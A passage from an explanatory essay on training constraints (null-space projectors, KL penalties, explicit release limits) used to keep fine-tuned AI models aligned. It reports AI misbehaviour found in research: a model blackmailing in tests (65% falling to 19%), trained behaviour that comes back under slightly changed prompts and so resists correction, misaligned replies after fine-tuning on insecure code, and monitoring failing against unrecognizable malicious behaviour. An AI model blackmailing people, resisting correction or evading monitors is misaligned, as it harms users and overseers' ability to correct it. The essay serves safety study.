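A constraint that preserves a model's current behaviour also preserves its errors. Suppose a layer has weights (2, 1), and a null-space projector protects its output of 2 on the input (1, 0). The developer later learns that the correct output is 3. The gradient for correcting this error points along (1, 0), so the projector removes all of it, however long training continues. Dropping (1, 0) from the protected list solves the problem only if no other protected input points in the same direction. If (2, 0) is also on the list, the projector stays the same.

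A KL penalty makes confident mistakes especially hard to correct. In the formula given earlier for Safe RLHF, a reward of r multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two possible answers, a correct one with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with a reward of 0. If the correct answer starts at 50%, its probability rises to 88%. If it starts at 1%, its probability rises only to about 7%, and it becomes the more likely answer only if β is below 0.22. In the algebra test, which used supervised training, the penalty similarly stopped the model from learning answers that contradicted what it already knew.

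The standard a developer uses to choose protected examples can also be wrong. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with a preference model, which scores replies by how well they match people's preferences. This worked less well than using a language model instructed to reject bad behaviour. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in these dilemmas. A constraint built from the replies it scored highest could have preserved the same errors.

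Old behaviour can persist even without a constraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Greenblatt et al investigate* recounts how Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude towards harmful behaviour, but slight changes to the training prompts made it behave well again. This was welcome because the earlier behaviour was good. A correction to a harmful model might be just as fragile, and a constraint protecting the old behaviour would make correction even harder.

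Someone therefore has to decide which behaviours to protect and when to stop protecting them. This is easier if the constraint consists of examples, because people can inspect each one and remove it if necessary. The weight differences used by Safe LoRA and AsFT combine everything the model learned in alignment training, so a developer cannot remove one mistaken behaviour from the constraint by deleting an entry.

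### The case for explicit limits

An auditor can check an explicit limit, such as compliance with at most 2% of harmful requests from a specified source, by testing the finished model on new requests from that source. The auditor doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. A statement that general data made up 5% of the training mixture describes the training method but sets no standard for how the finished model should behave.

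Explicit limits also make the trade-off easier to discuss. If a model misses its limit, the developer can report by how much. If the limit slows learning on the new task, the developer can use the Lagrange multiplier to estimate how much performance a looser limit would gain. Anyone who wants to relax the limit has to propose a new number and defend it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how a public record of changes can work, though it covers company goals rather than training constraints. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was January 1, 2027. The archive keeps the original wording and records that Anthropic completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the current list on October 19.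 A record for a training constraint could similarly include the measure, the limit, the result at release and the reason for every change. Without such a record, a developer could quietly loosen the limit whenever a model failed.

People can't enforce a limit on harm they can't recognize. *Returning to ARC* argues that even optimists about monitoring and safer training incentives expect these methods to fail eventually, once people can't recognize malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

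Retraining on mixed data has stronger experimental support as a way to prevent emergent misalignment. It worked in Kaczér and colleagues' tests without hindering learning, as the KL penalty had. Better original training can also improve the behaviour that later constraints preserve. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not fully understand why the documents work better than conversations containing the same information, so it is hard to predict where the benefits will stop.

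A developer can use both approaches and still commit to an explicit limit on misaligned replies at release. The limit would have to cover general questions as well as the customer's subject, and take into account how rarely the original model misbehaved. Kaczér and colleagues' model gave misaligned replies to 0.08% of general questions before fine-tuning, and to 4.0% after fine-tuning on insecure code without a defence. It would have met a 5% limit despite this fiftyfold increase.
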